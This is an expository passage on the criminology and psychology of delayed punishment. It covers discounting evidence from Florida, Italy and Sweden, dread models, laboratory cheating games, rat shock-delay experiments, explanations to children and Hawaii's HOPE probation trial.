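Lee and McCrary (2009), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, found an even weaker response to longer sentences. They used records from 1995 to 2002 to follow young people in Florida with a felony arrest before age 17. Offences from their eighteenth birthday onwards went to adult courts, and the expected time in custody after an arrest rose by about 230%. If young people took this into account, their offending should have dropped sharply on that day. It fell by about 2%, and the margin of error excluded a fall of 11% or more.

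Lee and McCrary infer that these young people were very impatient. Someone who hardly cares what happens to him in six months has little reason to fear a five-year sentence more than a one-year one. Lee and McCrary's point estimates imply a yearly discount factor of at most 0.022, although larger values remain statistically possible. At 0.022, the first year of a life sentence would carry about 98% of its weight. They calculate that making sentences 10% longer would reduce offending by young people by 1.3% at most. Longer sentences can still prevent crime by keeping people locked up, but the threat of them adds little deterrence.

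Impatience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Lee and McCrary's main model, a yearly discount factor of 0.95 implied that the odds of arrest should fall by about 94% at eighteen, and a factor of 0.01 still implied a fall of about 79%. To match the largest drop that the data allowed, they needed a daily factor of 0.71, at which a penalty one week away would keep only 9% of its weight. The figure of 0.022 a year comes from a version with looser assumptions about how much people gain from crimes.

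It seems more plausible that many of these teenagers didn't know how much the penalties would change. Mastrobuoni and Rivers cite American survey evidence that young people underestimate the change. They expect the Italian ex-prisoners, whose average age was 38, to have known their situation much better, because their early release came with the condition about pardoned time. Someone who has never heard of a penalty ignores it however soon it would come, so researchers who look only at behaviour can mistake ignorance for heavy discounting.

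### When the whole sentence starts late

A slow trial delays the whole sentence, including its first year. According to Dušek and Traxler (2015), in *Experience with Punishment and Specific Deterrence*, the economic models of Davis (1988) and Listokin (2007) predict that a shorter delay deters crime more because offenders discount the future. In Davis's model, some people are more inclined to commit crimes than others ultimately because their attitudes toward the future differ. A stricter penalty reduces crime by lowering the present value of offending, and delaying the penalty raises that value again.

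Two people who receive the same sentence for the same crime therefore don't face the same deterrent if one can expect a much slower trial. A judge could try to compensate for a longer delay with a longer sentence, but the extra time would again come at the end. For an offender with a yearly factor of 0.74, a sentence that started a year late would have to last about three years and two months to weigh as much as a two-year sentence that started immediately. If it started two years late, it would have to last almost six years. With a delay of more than about two years and eight months, even a life sentence would weigh less than the immediate two-year sentence.

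Bentham's remedy therefore has a limit when the penalty is prison, and heavy discounters reach it quickly. For an offender with a discount factor of 0.95, a sentence of about two years and four months would still make up for a three-year delay. These calculations assume that he is free until the sentence begins. If the authorities hold him in custody before trial, much of his punishment may come early even if the verdict is delayed.

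The Italian estimate doesn't directly measure the effect of slow trials. Mastrobuoni and Rivers compared additions to the end of a sentence, and they assumed in their model that the first month in prison comes immediately. To apply their discount factor to the time before a trial, we must also assume that offenders discount a year of waiting in freedom the same way as a year in prison.

### Impatience about money

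Most research on how offenders discount asks them about money. In 1966, 13-year-olds at practically all schools in the Stockholm area said on a questionnaire whether they would rather have the equivalent of about $140 now or $1,400 in five years, in 2013 prices. Åkerlund, Golsteyn and colleagues (2014), in *Time Preferences and Criminal Behavior*, linked the answers of 6,749 boys to records of their criminal convictions between ages 15 and 31. A child who found the two sums equally attractive would have a yearly discount factor of about 0.63, so those who preferred the smaller sum discounted even more heavily.

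About 29% of the boys later had a conviction. After adjusting for cognitive test scores and parents' education and income, the researchers found that boys who had said they would certainly wait were 9 percentage points less likely to have one than boys who had said they would certainly take the money immediately. The link was clearer for property crime than for violent crime. When the researchers also adjusted for the boys' own schooling, most of the differences shrank by about 40%, so impatience may lead to crime partly by leading boys to leave school early.

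But boys who would "probably" take the money now were 10 percentage points less likely to have a conviction than those who would "certainly" take it, and no more likely to have one than the boys who would wait. If more discounting steadily led to more crime, their conviction rate should have fallen between those of the other two groups. Åkerlund and colleagues suggest that only extremely heavy discounting may matter. The boys who were certain might also have differed in some other way, such as not trusting anyone to pay them after five years.

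Studies of adults have mostly had similar results. *Value preference in forensic population* (Sebalo, Darashkevich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of people with criminal convictions. Nine compared them with people who had none, and seven of those nine found that the offenders discounted future rewards more steeply. In a New Zealand study of 133 people, non-offenders on average valued $2,520 in a year as much as $1,000 now, while offenders wanted $8,183. These answers imply yearly discount factors of about 0.40 and 0.12.

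The two studies in the review that followed people over time had different results. Among 411 men in the Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development, those who preferred money sooner had slightly more convictions over their adult lives. A Dutch study of just over 200 parolees with substance use disorders found no link between discounting and new crimes over an average of 14 months. It tested discounting more thoroughly than the Cambridge study, which used only three questions, but its follow-up was far shorter.

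One objection to all of this evidence is that wanting money sooner is different from caring less about later penalties. A man may choose $1,000 now over a larger sum later because his rent is due, or because he doubts he will ever receive the larger sum. Neither reason makes a prison term next year less unpleasant to him. People also often discount losses less than gains, and some dread a penalty more the longer they have to wait for it. Sebalo and colleagues themselves warn that people who discount money may not discount other things in the same way, and recommend that researchers use rewards that fit the behaviour they want to explain.

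*The commission of crime from the perspective of decision-making differences* (2022) gives some support to the objection. In this study of 1,154 people in China, discounting of money and sensitivity to punishment each predicted whether someone was an offender when both were in the same analysis, but sensitivity to punishment was the stronger predictor. So a questionnaire about money seems to miss much of how offenders differ from other people in their response to penalties.

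An experiment that changed people's discounting and then observed their conduct would be more informative than a correlation. *Episodic Future Thinking about the Ideal Self Induces Lower Discounting* (2017) reports that imagining their ideal future selves made people discount less and reduced their inclination to cheat. But thinking about one's ideal self could discourage cheating for other reasons, even in someone who gave no thought to later consequences.

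The objection has less force against the estimates from Italy and Florida, because they come from people's responses to the threat of prison rather than choices about money. These estimates support the claim that later years in prison deter less than earlier ones, but they differ greatly in how much less. In the worked example, offsetting a one-year delay would take a penalty of about 1,081 if offenders discounted like the Italian ex-prisoners, and more than 36,000 at a yearly factor of 0.022.

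## The view that delay matters little or can deter more

Sceptics reply to the first account that people remember what they did and can reason about it, so a delay of months need not stop them from connecting a penalty with an act, as a delay of seconds can for a rat. They reply to the second that waiting for a penalty is itself unpleasant, which can make up for the lower weight people give to a later penalty.

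### Certainty as a rival explanation

Alexander Wagenaar, an epidemiologist at the University of Florida, led a study of laws that take away a drunk driver's licence immediately instead of after a conviction, which can take up to a year in some US states. According to Time, he attributed the faster penalty's greater effect to a basic principle that works on humans just as well as on laboratory rats. But a year is far longer than any delay in the rat experiments, and a driver who loses his licence after a year knows why he lost it.

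In *Celerity and Deterrence*, the criminologists Pratt and Turanovic (2018) discuss psychological research suggesting that even a tiny delay weakens a punishment unless words or thoughts connect it to the act. People who face the law usually make that connection already, so a faster court would do little to strengthen it.

Sceptics credit certainty with much of the apparent success of prompt penalties. Taking away a licence at arrest makes the penalty surer as well as faster, since it no longer depends on a court convicting the driver. In a randomized trial that Nagin describes, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski tested ways to make people pay court-ordered fines. They found that the threat of imminent jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive, and called this "the miracle of the cells". Nagin counts the trial as evidence for certainty, because people who faced the threat were very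 likely to go to jail if they didn't pay. However, jail was also imminent, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from speed.

Studies of actual offenders have had mixed results. *Deterrence and the Celerity of the Death Penalty* (1980) found no evidence that faster executions reduce homicide, while *Assessing the celerity of arrest on 3-year recidivism patterns* (2015) linked faster arrests to less reoffending.

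### Asking people about drink-driving

Surveys can measure the certainty, severity and speed of punishment separately. Nagin and Pogarsky (2001), in *Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats*, surveyed 252 students at the University of Arizona about drinking and driving. The certainty and severity of the penalty predicted offending, but its speed did not. Certainty was by far a more robust deterrent than severity.

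Mild discounting would also explain this result, which sceptics often cite. Someone with a discount factor of 0.95 a year gives a penalty only about 2.5% less weight if it comes six months later. A survey of 252 people could easily miss an effect that small. Certainty and severity can vary far more, since one penalty can easily be twice as likely or twice as large as another.

Some of the survey's other results favour the discounting view. Severity had less influence on more present-oriented students, as one would expect if they gave later consequences less weight. The students also seemed to fear the non-legal consequences of a conviction at least as much as the legal penalty. If those consequences begin when friends and employers hear of the case, a slow court delays only part of what people fear.

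*Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) argues that certainty, severity and speed interact, and that most researchers have missed this by examining one at a time, usually certainty. The formula for expected cost shows how an interaction could hide an effect of speed. Suppose a delay reduces the weight people give a penalty of 1,000 by a fifth. The delay lowers the expected penalty by 50 (from 250 to 200) if the chance of punishment is 25%, but by only 4 (from 20 to 16) if the chance is 2%. A survey of people who think they will almost certainly escape punishment could therefore find no effect of speed, even if speed mattered a great deal to people who expected to be caught.

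Some people don't think about the penalty at all. In *Time and Punishment*, Nagin and Pogarsky (2004) used data on 6,504 American adolescents to distinguish discounting from poor impulse control (failing to consider the future). Discounting was the better predictor of property offences, and only poor impulse control predicted violence. They did not compare prompt penalties with late ones in this study. But if a young man hit someone without considering the consequences, holding the trial six months earlier would probably not have stopped him. Sceptics can't say that certainty would have deterred him either, since he would have ignored the likelihood of the penalty as well as its date.

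For *Hyperbolic Time Discounting, Offender Time Preferences and Deterrence* (2012), Loughran, Paternoster and Weiss gave 478 undergraduates a hypothetical scenario about drunk driving. Delaying the costs of the drive, by a month for instance, affected the students' intentions less than delaying its benefits. Loughran and colleagues suggest that researchers investigate the possibility of negative discount rates. A person with a negative discount rate gives a later penalty more weight than the same penalty now, so his discount weight D(t) would be above 1 and delay would strengthen the threat.

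Both drink-driving studies rely on what students said they would do. Someone filling in a questionnaire probably thinks about penalties more carefully than someone leaving a bar, and students have unusually good reasons to care about their future. The studies may therefore underestimate how much the average drunk driver discounts delayed penalties.

### Wanting to get it over with

It's hard to see why anyone would give a later fine more weight than an immediate one, since, as Nagin points out, it is always advantageous to put off paying. But he sees nothing irrational in wanting to get other punishments over with. Someone facing three months without a driving licence, for example, may prefer to lose it now so that they can later take a job that needs a car.

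Jaynes and Wilson tested this by asking which timing people prefer. The traditional argument for celerity assumes that swift punishment is more unpleasant than delayed punishment, so people should prefer delay. But young adults given scenarios that varied the type, severity and timing of the sanction strongly and consistently preferred immediate sanctions. The preference was less clear for financial sanctions, which fits Nagin's reasoning about fines. Jaynes and Wilson suggest that people want to avoid the negative emotions that come with a delay.

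If people would rather have a penalty today than next year, they must find next year's penalty worse in some way, so it ought to deter them more. But this holds only if the penalty is equally certain at both dates. Even if people consistently prefer the earlier penalty, that preference may be too weak to outweigh the gain from a crime.

Johannes Buckenmaier and colleagues note in *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* that studies have consistently found that people discount later losses less than later gains. Researchers have not settled whether the discount rate for losses is positive, zero or negative. If it were zero, a penalty would have the same weight at any delay. But the estimate from the Italian pardon suggests that some people discount a threatened loss heavily, by about a quarter each year.

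### How dread can outweigh discounting

In 1987, the economist George Loewenstein proposed that people partly experience an event before it happens, by looking forward to a good one and dreading a bad one. An offender facing a delayed penalty therefore suffers during the wait as well as when the penalty comes. A longer wait may lead him to discount the penalty itself, but it also gives him more time to dread it.

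Buckenmaier and colleagues put this into a formula. Let δ be the discount factor for one period, and let γ be the strength of dread one period before the penalty, as a share of the penalty itself. Two periods before, the dread is γ², and three periods before, it is γ³. The offender discounts future dread just as he discounts the future penalty. If the penalty comes three periods after the act, its total weight is

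δ³ + δ²γ + δγ² + γ³

The first term is the discounted penalty, and the other three are the dread he feels in each period of waiting.

In the earlier worked example, the crime brings a gain of 200 and a one-in-four chance of a 1,000 penalty, and the offender learns right after the crime whether the penalty is coming. Suppose he discounts heavily, by a factor of 0.95 a month, and γ is 0.3. With a three-month delay, the penalty itself counts for 214 when he is deciding. The dread adds 7 for the first month, 21 for the second and 68 for the third, for a total of 310.

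| Delay | Expected penalty with discounting only | With discounting and dread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 250 |
| 1 month | 238 | 313 |
| 3 months | 214 | 310 |
| 6 months | 184 | 269 |
| 12 months | 135 | 197 |

With discounting alone, a penalty six months away does not deter him, because its discounted weight of 184 is less than the gain of 200. When he also counts the dread, the same penalty deters him more than an immediate one would. For a one-month delay to have this effect, γ only needs to exceed 0.05, the share of the penalty's weight that he discounts in a month.

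However, the total peaks at about 319 for a delay of two months, and by twelve months it no longer deters him. Most of the dread comes shortly before the penalty, so when the penalty is far away he discounts the dread as well. This kind of dread could therefore strengthen a penalty that comes within a few months but add little when the delay lasts years. That may be why the Italian ex-prisoners with the longest original sentences hardly responded to extra time that would begin only after a long new sentence.

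The value of 0.3 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. With γ at 0.02, every delay would weaken the threat. The calculation also assumes that the offender foresees his own dread. If he thinks about the prison term but not the months of dread before it, the dread can add to his punishment but won't have deterred him. He might expect it the next time, so dread could be a stronger deterrent for people who have already been through a slow case.

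Dread and the weak discounting of losses are not independent evidence. When people say how bad a loss next year would be, their answers may already include the dread they expect to feel. Dread may therefore partly explain why they seem to discount losses so little. Anyone who estimated a discount rate from such answers and then added dread would count the dread twice.

### A cheating game with delayed news and delayed penalties

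Buckenmaier and colleagues tested these ideas with 296 people at a Harvard laboratory. Participants played 28 rounds of a card game in which they guessed which of 32 cards a computer had drawn. A correct guess earned 10 units, worth a dollar, and a wrong guess earned 4, so an honest guess earned about 4.2 units on average. In four of the rounds, participants could cheat and be sure of earning 10 units. Cheating could also hurt others, because each participant had a charity fund of 250 units that shrank by 50 each time they cheated. At the end, the researchers picked one participant at random and donated what was left in that person's fund to Doctors Without Borders.

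Every act of cheating led to an investigation that had a 25% chance of detecting it. Detected cheaters lost 10 units, sat out one round, and had to wait 60 seconds before continuing. Cheating still paid about 6.5 units on average, so a participant who cared only about expected money would always have cheated.

The researchers varied when participants heard the result of the investigation and when any penalty took effect. After each opportunity to cheat, there were at least five rounds without one, so the penalty for one act always came before the next decision. In the table, round 1 is the round with the opportunity to cheat.

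| News of the result | Penalty, if any | Share of opportunities in which people cheated | Cheating after a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Round 2 | 38.2% | 20.0% |
| Round 1 | Round 4 | 53.2% | 25.2% |
| Round 3 | Round 4 | 50.4% | 22.2% |
| Round 3 | Round 6 | 37.5% | 15.2% |

People cheated least when the news and the penalty both came as early as possible or both came as late as possible. The last column shows the same pattern. Its percentages are lower because they count only cheating that followed a participant's first offence, as a share of the maximum possible.

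Neither discounting nor dread predicts this pattern. Participants should have cheated most when the penalty came in round 6 if they discounted later penalties, or in round 2 if they dreaded later penalties strongly enough. In Loewenstein's formula, a medium delay can deter more than both a shorter and a longer one, but never less than both. Anxiety about the investigation doesn't explain the pattern either. In the two middle rows the penalty came in the same round, and people who had to wait for the news cheated about as often as people who heard it immediately.

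Buckenmaier and colleagues point to a more complicated theory by Baucells and Bellezza, in which people's point of comparison shifts while they wait for an event, so a penalty can hurt least after a medium delay. The 2018 version of *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* presented the theory as an explanation of the results, and the 2021 version adds that the experiment was not designed to test it. Because the theory allows several patterns, its fit with this one supports it only weakly until someone uses it to predict a new result.

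The pattern could be partly due to chance. Cheating was higher in the second row than in the first (p = 0.03) and the fourth (p = 0.02), but the third row's differences from the first and fourth were only marginally significant (p = 0.09 and 0.07). Four conditions allow six comparisons between pairs, and a common correction for that many would require a p-value below about 0.008, which none of these differences reaches. When the researchers analysed men and women separately, they found significant differences between the conditions only among the women.

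Even if the pattern is real, it is hard to tell what caused the low rate in the last row, because those participants waited for both the news and the penalty. To separate the effects of the two waits, the researchers would have needed a group that heard the news in round 1 and received the penalty in round 6. They recommend combining a late penalty with uncertainty, but elsewhere in the paper they judge that the delay alone was most likely responsible.

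The delays were also very short. A session lasted about 45 minutes, including the instructions and a questionnaire, so two rounds took three minutes or less on average. Nobody with an ordinary discount factor would give a penalty noticeably less weight for coming three minutes later, so discounting can't easily explain even the difference between the first two rows. The delay in the fine was also mostly nominal, since all participants received their earnings at the end of the session, and only the missed round and the 60-second wait actually came later.

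In the experiment, participants who had cheated before were more likely to cheat again if they had just been penalized, perhaps to recover what they had lost. This effect did not differ significantly between the four conditions, so the early penalty probably didn't reduce cheating by teaching people a lesson. They had read the rules beforehand and seem to have responded mainly to the threat.

### Who has something to dread

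Offenders can dread a penalty only if they know it may be coming, as a defendant on bail does. The drivers in Říčany mostly had nothing to dread until the ticket arrived, and after that they had only a $40 fine to dread for about two weeks.

Offenders who know they might be caught but have heard nothing are in between. Buckenmaier and colleagues cite an experiment by Kogler and colleagues (2016) in which people complied more with their taxes when they had to wait longer for the result of an audit. Those taxpayers knew a result was coming. Someone who took money from an employer two years ago may have worried at first and then decided that nobody had noticed. If most such thefts do stay hidden, he has little reason to expect much dread if he steals again.

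Buckenmaier and colleagues suggest that deliberately delaying punishment by the right amount, combined with some uncertainty, might be the most efficient solution, since immediate punishment can be expensive. In their game, however, the chance of detection stayed at 25% regardless of the delay, and the computer never accused an honest player. In a real court, witnesses forget and evidence disappears, so a delay can also lower the chance of a conviction, as Bentham warned. Innocent defendants would have to endure the same wait as guilty ones, even though they had obeyed the law.

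## Whether a signal or an explanation can make up for delay

If late penalties fail because learners can't connect them to the act, then anything that makes the connection should restore their effect. For example, a light could come on when a rat presses a lever and stay on until the shock, or a parent could tell a child, before sending him to his room in the evening, that this is for hitting his sister in the morning. Cues and statements like these are bridging signals. They don't make the penalty come sooner, so they can be used to test whether delay keeps learners from connecting the penalty to the act or only makes the penalty matter less to them.

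### What each view predicts

Suppose rats choose a lever in 20% of trials when it brings an immediate shock, and in 60% when the shock comes 16 seconds later. If they choose it more often because the delay keeps them from connecting the lever with the shock, a perfect signal should bring the 60% back down to 20%. The signal should make no difference when the shock is immediate and help more as the delay grows, so the delay gradient would become flat.

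If the rats are discounting, they already know which lever brings the shock but care less about it because it is 16 seconds away. They would learn nothing new from a signal, so they should go on choosing that lever about 60% of the time. A signal might still help a little, because even someone who knows about a future penalty may not have it in mind when he acts.

A rat that has learned what the light means may find the light itself unpleasant. Psychologists call such a signal a conditioned punisher. Because the light acts as a small, immediate penalty, it could discourage even a rat that already knew its action led to the later punishment. The change in the shape of the gradient is therefore better evidence for the broken-link view than the fact that a signal helped.

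### A signal that filled a 24-second gap

In *The effect of delay of punishment on choice behavior*, Fleishman, Tedford and Perkins (1970) trained 24 rats to press two bars for a reward that came 30 seconds later. They then shocked the rats for pressing the bar they preferred, and recorded how far the rats shifted to the other bar over 120 choice trials. One group got the shock immediately and another got it after 24 seconds. A third group had the same delay, but with a signal between the press and the shock. The last group had the same signal and delay, and had also experienced 40 pairings of the signal with a shock before the test.

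The rats that got the late shock without a signal shifted significantly less than the other three groups, which were nearly identical. The signal therefore made a shock 24 seconds late about as effective as an immediate one. The 40 earlier pairings made no visible difference, which suggests that the rats in the third group quickly learned what the signal meant.

This is almost exactly what the broken-link view predicts. However, with an average of six rats per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between an immediate shock and a signalled one. It also used only one delay, so it can't show whether a signal flattens the gradient. Even the late shock came six seconds before the food, so the rats had no immediate reward to weigh against it, whereas most offences bring an immediate reward.

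### A light that left the gradient unchanged

Liley and colleagues tested a more ordinary temptation, in which the food came immediately and only the shock was delayed. Ten male and ten female rats chose between a lever that gave one pellet and a lever that gave three pellets and a shock of 0.35 milliamperes. Each session had six blocks of twelve trials. In the first two trials of each block, only one lever was available at a time, so the rats could learn what each lever currently did. They could choose freely in the other ten. The delay before the shock increased from zero to 16 seconds over the first five blocks, and the sixth block had no shock. After a safe choice, the apparatus added a pause as long as the delay, so neither lever saved time.

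The longer the delay, the more often the rats chose the three pellets and the shock. The delay always increased during a session, so the rats might also have been getting used to the shocks. They probably weren't getting hungrier, since they had been eating all along.

To test whether the rats had simply failed to connect the late shock with the lever, Liley and colleagues measured how much the rats moved while waiting. Rats tend to keep still when they expect pain, and these rats moved less after pressing the harmful lever than after pressing the safe one. The researchers took this to mean that the rats knew the shock was coming and discounted it. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the harmful lever had also just given the rats three pellets instead of one, so they could have learned that a shock follows three pellets without thinking of the shock when they chose a lever.

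The same rats then spent ten more days on a version of the task in which a light came on above the harmful lever after a press and stayed on until the shock. There was no light when the shock was immediate. With the light, the rats chose the harmful lever significantly less often (p = 0.001), and the effect was similar in males and females. But they still chose it more often as the delay grew, and the light did not significantly change the shape of that curve (p = 0.30).

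Neither view predicts this result. The light should have flattened the curve if the delay had broken the link, and it should have made little difference if the rats had known about the shock and discounted it. The light may have become a conditioned punisher. The total unpleasantness of the harmful lever would then be F × D(t) + c, where F × D(t) is the discounted shock and c is the unpleasantness of the light. If c were constant, the light would make the lever less attractive at every delay without changing the effect of delay.

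That explanation doesn't easily account for the first block, where the light never came on. There, c should have been zero and the rats should have chosen as before. If they avoided the lever more in that block too, they had probably become warier of it in general. Every rat did the version without the light first, so extra training could also have changed their choices, although the researchers had waited for those choices to settle. It's also possible that the light flattened the curve slightly but 20 rats were too few to show it.

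Liley and colleagues also tested whether impatience for food went with indifference to late shocks. They gave the rats a choice between one pellet immediately and three pellets after 0 to 16 seconds. If each rat had a single discount rate, the rats least willing to wait for food should also have been the most willing to accept a late shock. Among the 17 rats compared, the correlation between the areas under the food and shock curves was about −0.05. With so few rats, a moderate correlation is still possible (the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.52 to 0.44), but the result doesn't support a single discount rate. Rats could still discount shocks at a different rate from food.

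The difference in training may explain why the signal worked so much better in 1970. Fleishman and colleagues gave their rats 120 choice trials with the shock, which left little time to discover a link across 24 seconds. Liley's male rats took an average of 28 sessions, or about 2,000 trials, before their choices settled, and the females took 32 sessions. By then most of them had probably learned all they were going to learn about the lever. A signal may therefore help most while an animal is still working out what caused the shock, and the effect of delay that remains after that may be discounting. An experiment could test this by giving some rats the light from the first day and others no light at all.

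A signal may do little for some animals at any stage. In *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior*, delay weakened the effect of shocks more in rats that also resisted immediate shocks. More resistant rats tended to show less conditioned suppression, meaning they were less likely to stop what they were doing when a signal for a shock appeared. Greater appetite and lower sensitivity to pain did not explain their resistance. A warning light would probably help these rats least, although they are also the least restrained by delayed punishment.

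### Giving children a reason

People can use words to link a punishment to an act committed long before. In Aronfreed's theory, as Moffitt describes it, an adult can bring the act back to a child's mind by describing it during the punishment. The child then associates the unpleasantness with the description as well as with whatever the child is doing at the time. Later, when the child thinks of doing the same thing, the thought brings back some of the unpleasantness. Aronfreed believed this was one of the ways children learn to control themselves.

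In the late 1960s Aronfreed, Cheyne and Walters, and Parke tested the effect of explanations in experiments with forbidden toys. Some children were punished with little or no explanation, and others were also told why they should leave the toy alone, for example because it might break. Early punishment was again more effective when children heard no reason, but adding a reason made late punishment more effective and reduced the effect of timing.

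An explanation may make up for delay by connecting the punishment to the act, but a good reason can also change behaviour on its own. *Effects of rules and directed delays on components of children's inhibitory self-control* (1978) found that a general, positive rationale for holding back worked better than an arbitrary rule or no rule. A child who doesn't want to break the toy may leave it alone regardless of when, or whether, the adult said "no". Timing would then matter less because the punishment itself mattered less. To test whether the connection to the act makes the difference, an experimenter would need to compare giving a reason with only stating what the punishment was for.

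An adult can also link the act to a delayed punishment by describing the punishment before or during the act. Moffitt cites experiments by Maher (1956), Aronfreed (1966), and Fagan and Witryol (1966) in which verbal instructions made a delayed punishment more effective. But the instructions made the punishment seem more certain as well as more vivid. A child who becomes surer that a penalty will follow has more to fear even if he discounts it heavily, so these experiments don't favour either view.

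Warnings before a time-out raise the same difficulty. A time-out is a short period in which a child can't take part in enjoyable activities. *Time-Out with Young Children*, a review for practitioners, reports that children who got a warning averaged two time-outs, while those who got none averaged seven. The warning may have helped the children connect the act with the penalty, or it may just have convinced them that the parent was serious. The review also reports that children were less disruptive during a time-out if their parents first told them the reason. Less disruption makes the time-out easier to carry out, but it doesn't show that the children misbehaved less afterwards.

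Some clinicians have bridged the delay by having clients imagine the consequences. Moffitt describes how Guidry (1975) had a client who stole compulsively imagine being caught and disgraced whenever he felt the urge. The client's thefts fell by 90% over a ten-month follow-up. Davison (1969) had a child vividly imagine his father's anger each time he thought of doing something forbidden. Both methods produce something unpleasant at the moment of temptation, when even an offender who discounts delayed consequences would give it full weight. They could therefore work on someone who already understood the link between the act and its punishment. But these are single cases, and Guidry's client may have had other reasons to stop stealing.

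### Replaying the act before a late penalty

Meindl and Casey reviewed strategies for carers and therapists who have to punish late, and explained how each one lets a delayed punisher suppress behaviour. They also suggested strategies that nobody had yet investigated. The simplest strategy is to describe the act to the child, but this depends on how well the child understands language, so some therapists have shown or repeated the act instead.

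Van Houten and Rolider (1988), in *Recreating the scene*, worked with two developmentally delayed children who had several severe behaviour problems. Before punishing a child late, they guided the child through the same behaviour again, in the situation where it had first occurred. The procedure suppressed the behaviour. This result fits Mowrer's explanation of punishment, in which fear attaches to the sensations of making a movement. The child feels those sensations again just before the punishment. In a sense the punishment isn't delayed, since the adult punishes the repeat immediately. A therapist can only use the procedure for acts that are safe to repeat, and being led into an act and then punished for it might confuse a child who doesn't understand the purpose.

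Showing a recording of the act avoids the need to repeat it. *Using Video to Bridge the Gap* (2017) tested a treatment in which a time-out came 15 minutes after the problem behaviour, and the child watched a video of the behaviour immediately before the time-out. The treatment worked, even though the delay was far longer than those in the rat experiments. But the treatment combined the video with other components, so its success doesn't by itself show how much the video contributed.

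Late time-outs can work quite well anyway. *Effects of delayed time-out on problem behavior of preschool children* (Slocum, Vollmer and Donaldson, 2019) reports on four children who had been aggressive, destroyed property or broken rules. The behaviour decreased in all the children who got delayed time-outs, and in three of the four it stayed low even with a delay of 90 to 120 seconds. Time-out can evidently still work on a preschool child after a delay several times as long as the one that weakened the shock for Fleishman's rats. To show that a replay made a late penalty work, a study therefore needs to test the same penalty, equally late, without the replay.

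### Late penalties in a contribution game

Adults who know the rules of a game may still lose track of which penalty belongs to which act, even if they don't need a signal to understand what the penalties are for. Waichman and Stenzel (2019), in *When punishment strikes late*, examined this with a public-goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a common fund. The fund grows and the players share it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping his own money and sharing what the others put in. In many versions, players can also pay to reduce the earnings of someone who contributes too little, which economists call peer punishment.

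In most of these experiments the punishment takes effect immediately. Waichman and Stenzel made it take effect five periods after a player had imposed it. They expected that the delay could prevent the punished player from responding at once and weaken the perceived link between the punishment and what he had done. Even when both the penalty and the news of it came late, peer punishment was very effective at getting people to contribute. But it was efficient only when the experiment drew attention to the link between the punishment and past contributions.

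Efficiency is a stricter test than cooperation because punishment uses up money. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and the fund grows by 60%. Each player ends the round with 20 tokens if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes everything, so full cooperation gains the group 48 tokens. If it costs one token to take three from another player, each punishment destroys four tokens, and twelve punishments in a round would leave a fully cooperating group no richer than if nobody had contributed.

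The players probably contributed because they foresaw punishment, which only requires understanding the rules. Linking each deduction to the round it punished may have mattered more for avoiding waste. A player who contributes little could be punished in five periods before the first punishment takes effect. If he has started contributing more by then and can't tell that the deductions are for earlier rounds, he may conclude that contributing doesn't help, or punish others in return. This is a guess, but it would explain how a late penalty could deter well and still cost more than it was worth.

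The result may also depend on the game. *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Rand, 2026) reports an experiment with 7,100 participants and 360 versions of the game that differed in 14 features. Punishment raised welfare by 43% in the most favourable version and reduced it by 44% in the least favourable. With so much variation, a single experiment can show that a clear link sometimes determines whether late punishment is beneficial, but not how often.

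### What a bridge can't restore

To account for offenders who don't connect the penalty with the act, we can add a factor a to the formula for expected cost, the chance that an offender makes the connection. A past penalty then counts for p × a × F × D(t) when he next has the opportunity to offend. The best possible explanation raises a to 1 but doesn't change D(t).

In the earlier example, an offence brought a gain of 200 and a one-in-four chance of a 1,000 penalty. Suppose the penalty comes after a year and offenders connect it to the offence only half the time. For someone with a discount factor of 0.95 a year, the threat counts for 119. A perfect explanation doubles that to 238, which is enough to deter him. For the hyperbolic discounter, it raises the threat from 57 to 114, which is still too little to deter him. An explanation helps most when confusion, rather than discounting, is the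 main problem. Adults under law usually know what their penalty is for, so an explanation helps them less than it helps a young child or a rat.

A signal at the time of the act can do more, because it can be unpleasant in itself and can stop the offender from repeating the act before the penalty arrives. If the cameras in Říčany flashed, a driver would know that day that a fine was probably coming, instead of speeding past them for another month. But somebody or something has to detect the act first. An auditor who discovers a theft two years later can use the records to explain exactly what the penalty is for, much as someone could use a log to explain a penalty to an AI agent, but it is too late to warn the thief before the thefts that followed.

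## Programmes that make punishment both swift and certain

Programmes in several US states punish drug use by people on probation, or drunk driving, within hours or days of detecting it. Advocates of swift punishment often cite these programmes, but each also made punishment more likely, so a fall in offending doesn't show how much speed contributed.

### Hawaii's HOPE probation

People on probation serve their sentence in the community as long as they meet certain conditions, such as avoiding drugs and keeping appointments with a probation officer. If they don't, a judge can revoke the probation and send them to prison. In 2004 Steven Alm, a judge in Honolulu, noticed that officers often asked him to revoke someone's probation only after about ten violations. Officers had usually just given a warning for the earlier ones. Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers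 with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, explain that a request for revocation took about four hours to prepare, so an officer who saw a dozen violations a week would have needed about 50 hours just to report them. Officers therefore let most violations pass, which gave probationers little reason to comply, and they kept breaking the conditions.

Alm's solution was Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE). At an opening hearing, a judge warns probationers that every violation will lead to jail. Each probationer gets a colour and phones a hotline every morning. If his colour comes up, he must take a drug test before 2 p.m. that day. In the first two months this happens about six times a month. Anyone who fails goes straight into custody, and about 70% of hearings take place within 72 hours. The usual penalty is a few days in jail, with longer stays for further violations. Officers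 report a violation on a two-page form that takes a few minutes to fill in. Only people who ask for drug treatment or keep failing tests receive it.

Hawken and Kleiman tested HOPE in a randomized trial that began in October 2007. Probation officers picked out 493 people who seemed especially likely to fail on probation, and a computer assigned 330 of them to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation.

| Outcome over one year | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
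|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments | 9% | 23% |
| Positive drug tests | 13% | 46% |
| People with a new arrest | 21% | 47% |
| People who had their probation revoked | 7% | 15% |
| Average sentence to jail or prison | 138 days | 267 days |

All these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). The difference in drug tests may understate the effect, because people on ordinary probation knew the date of each test and could stop using drugs in time.

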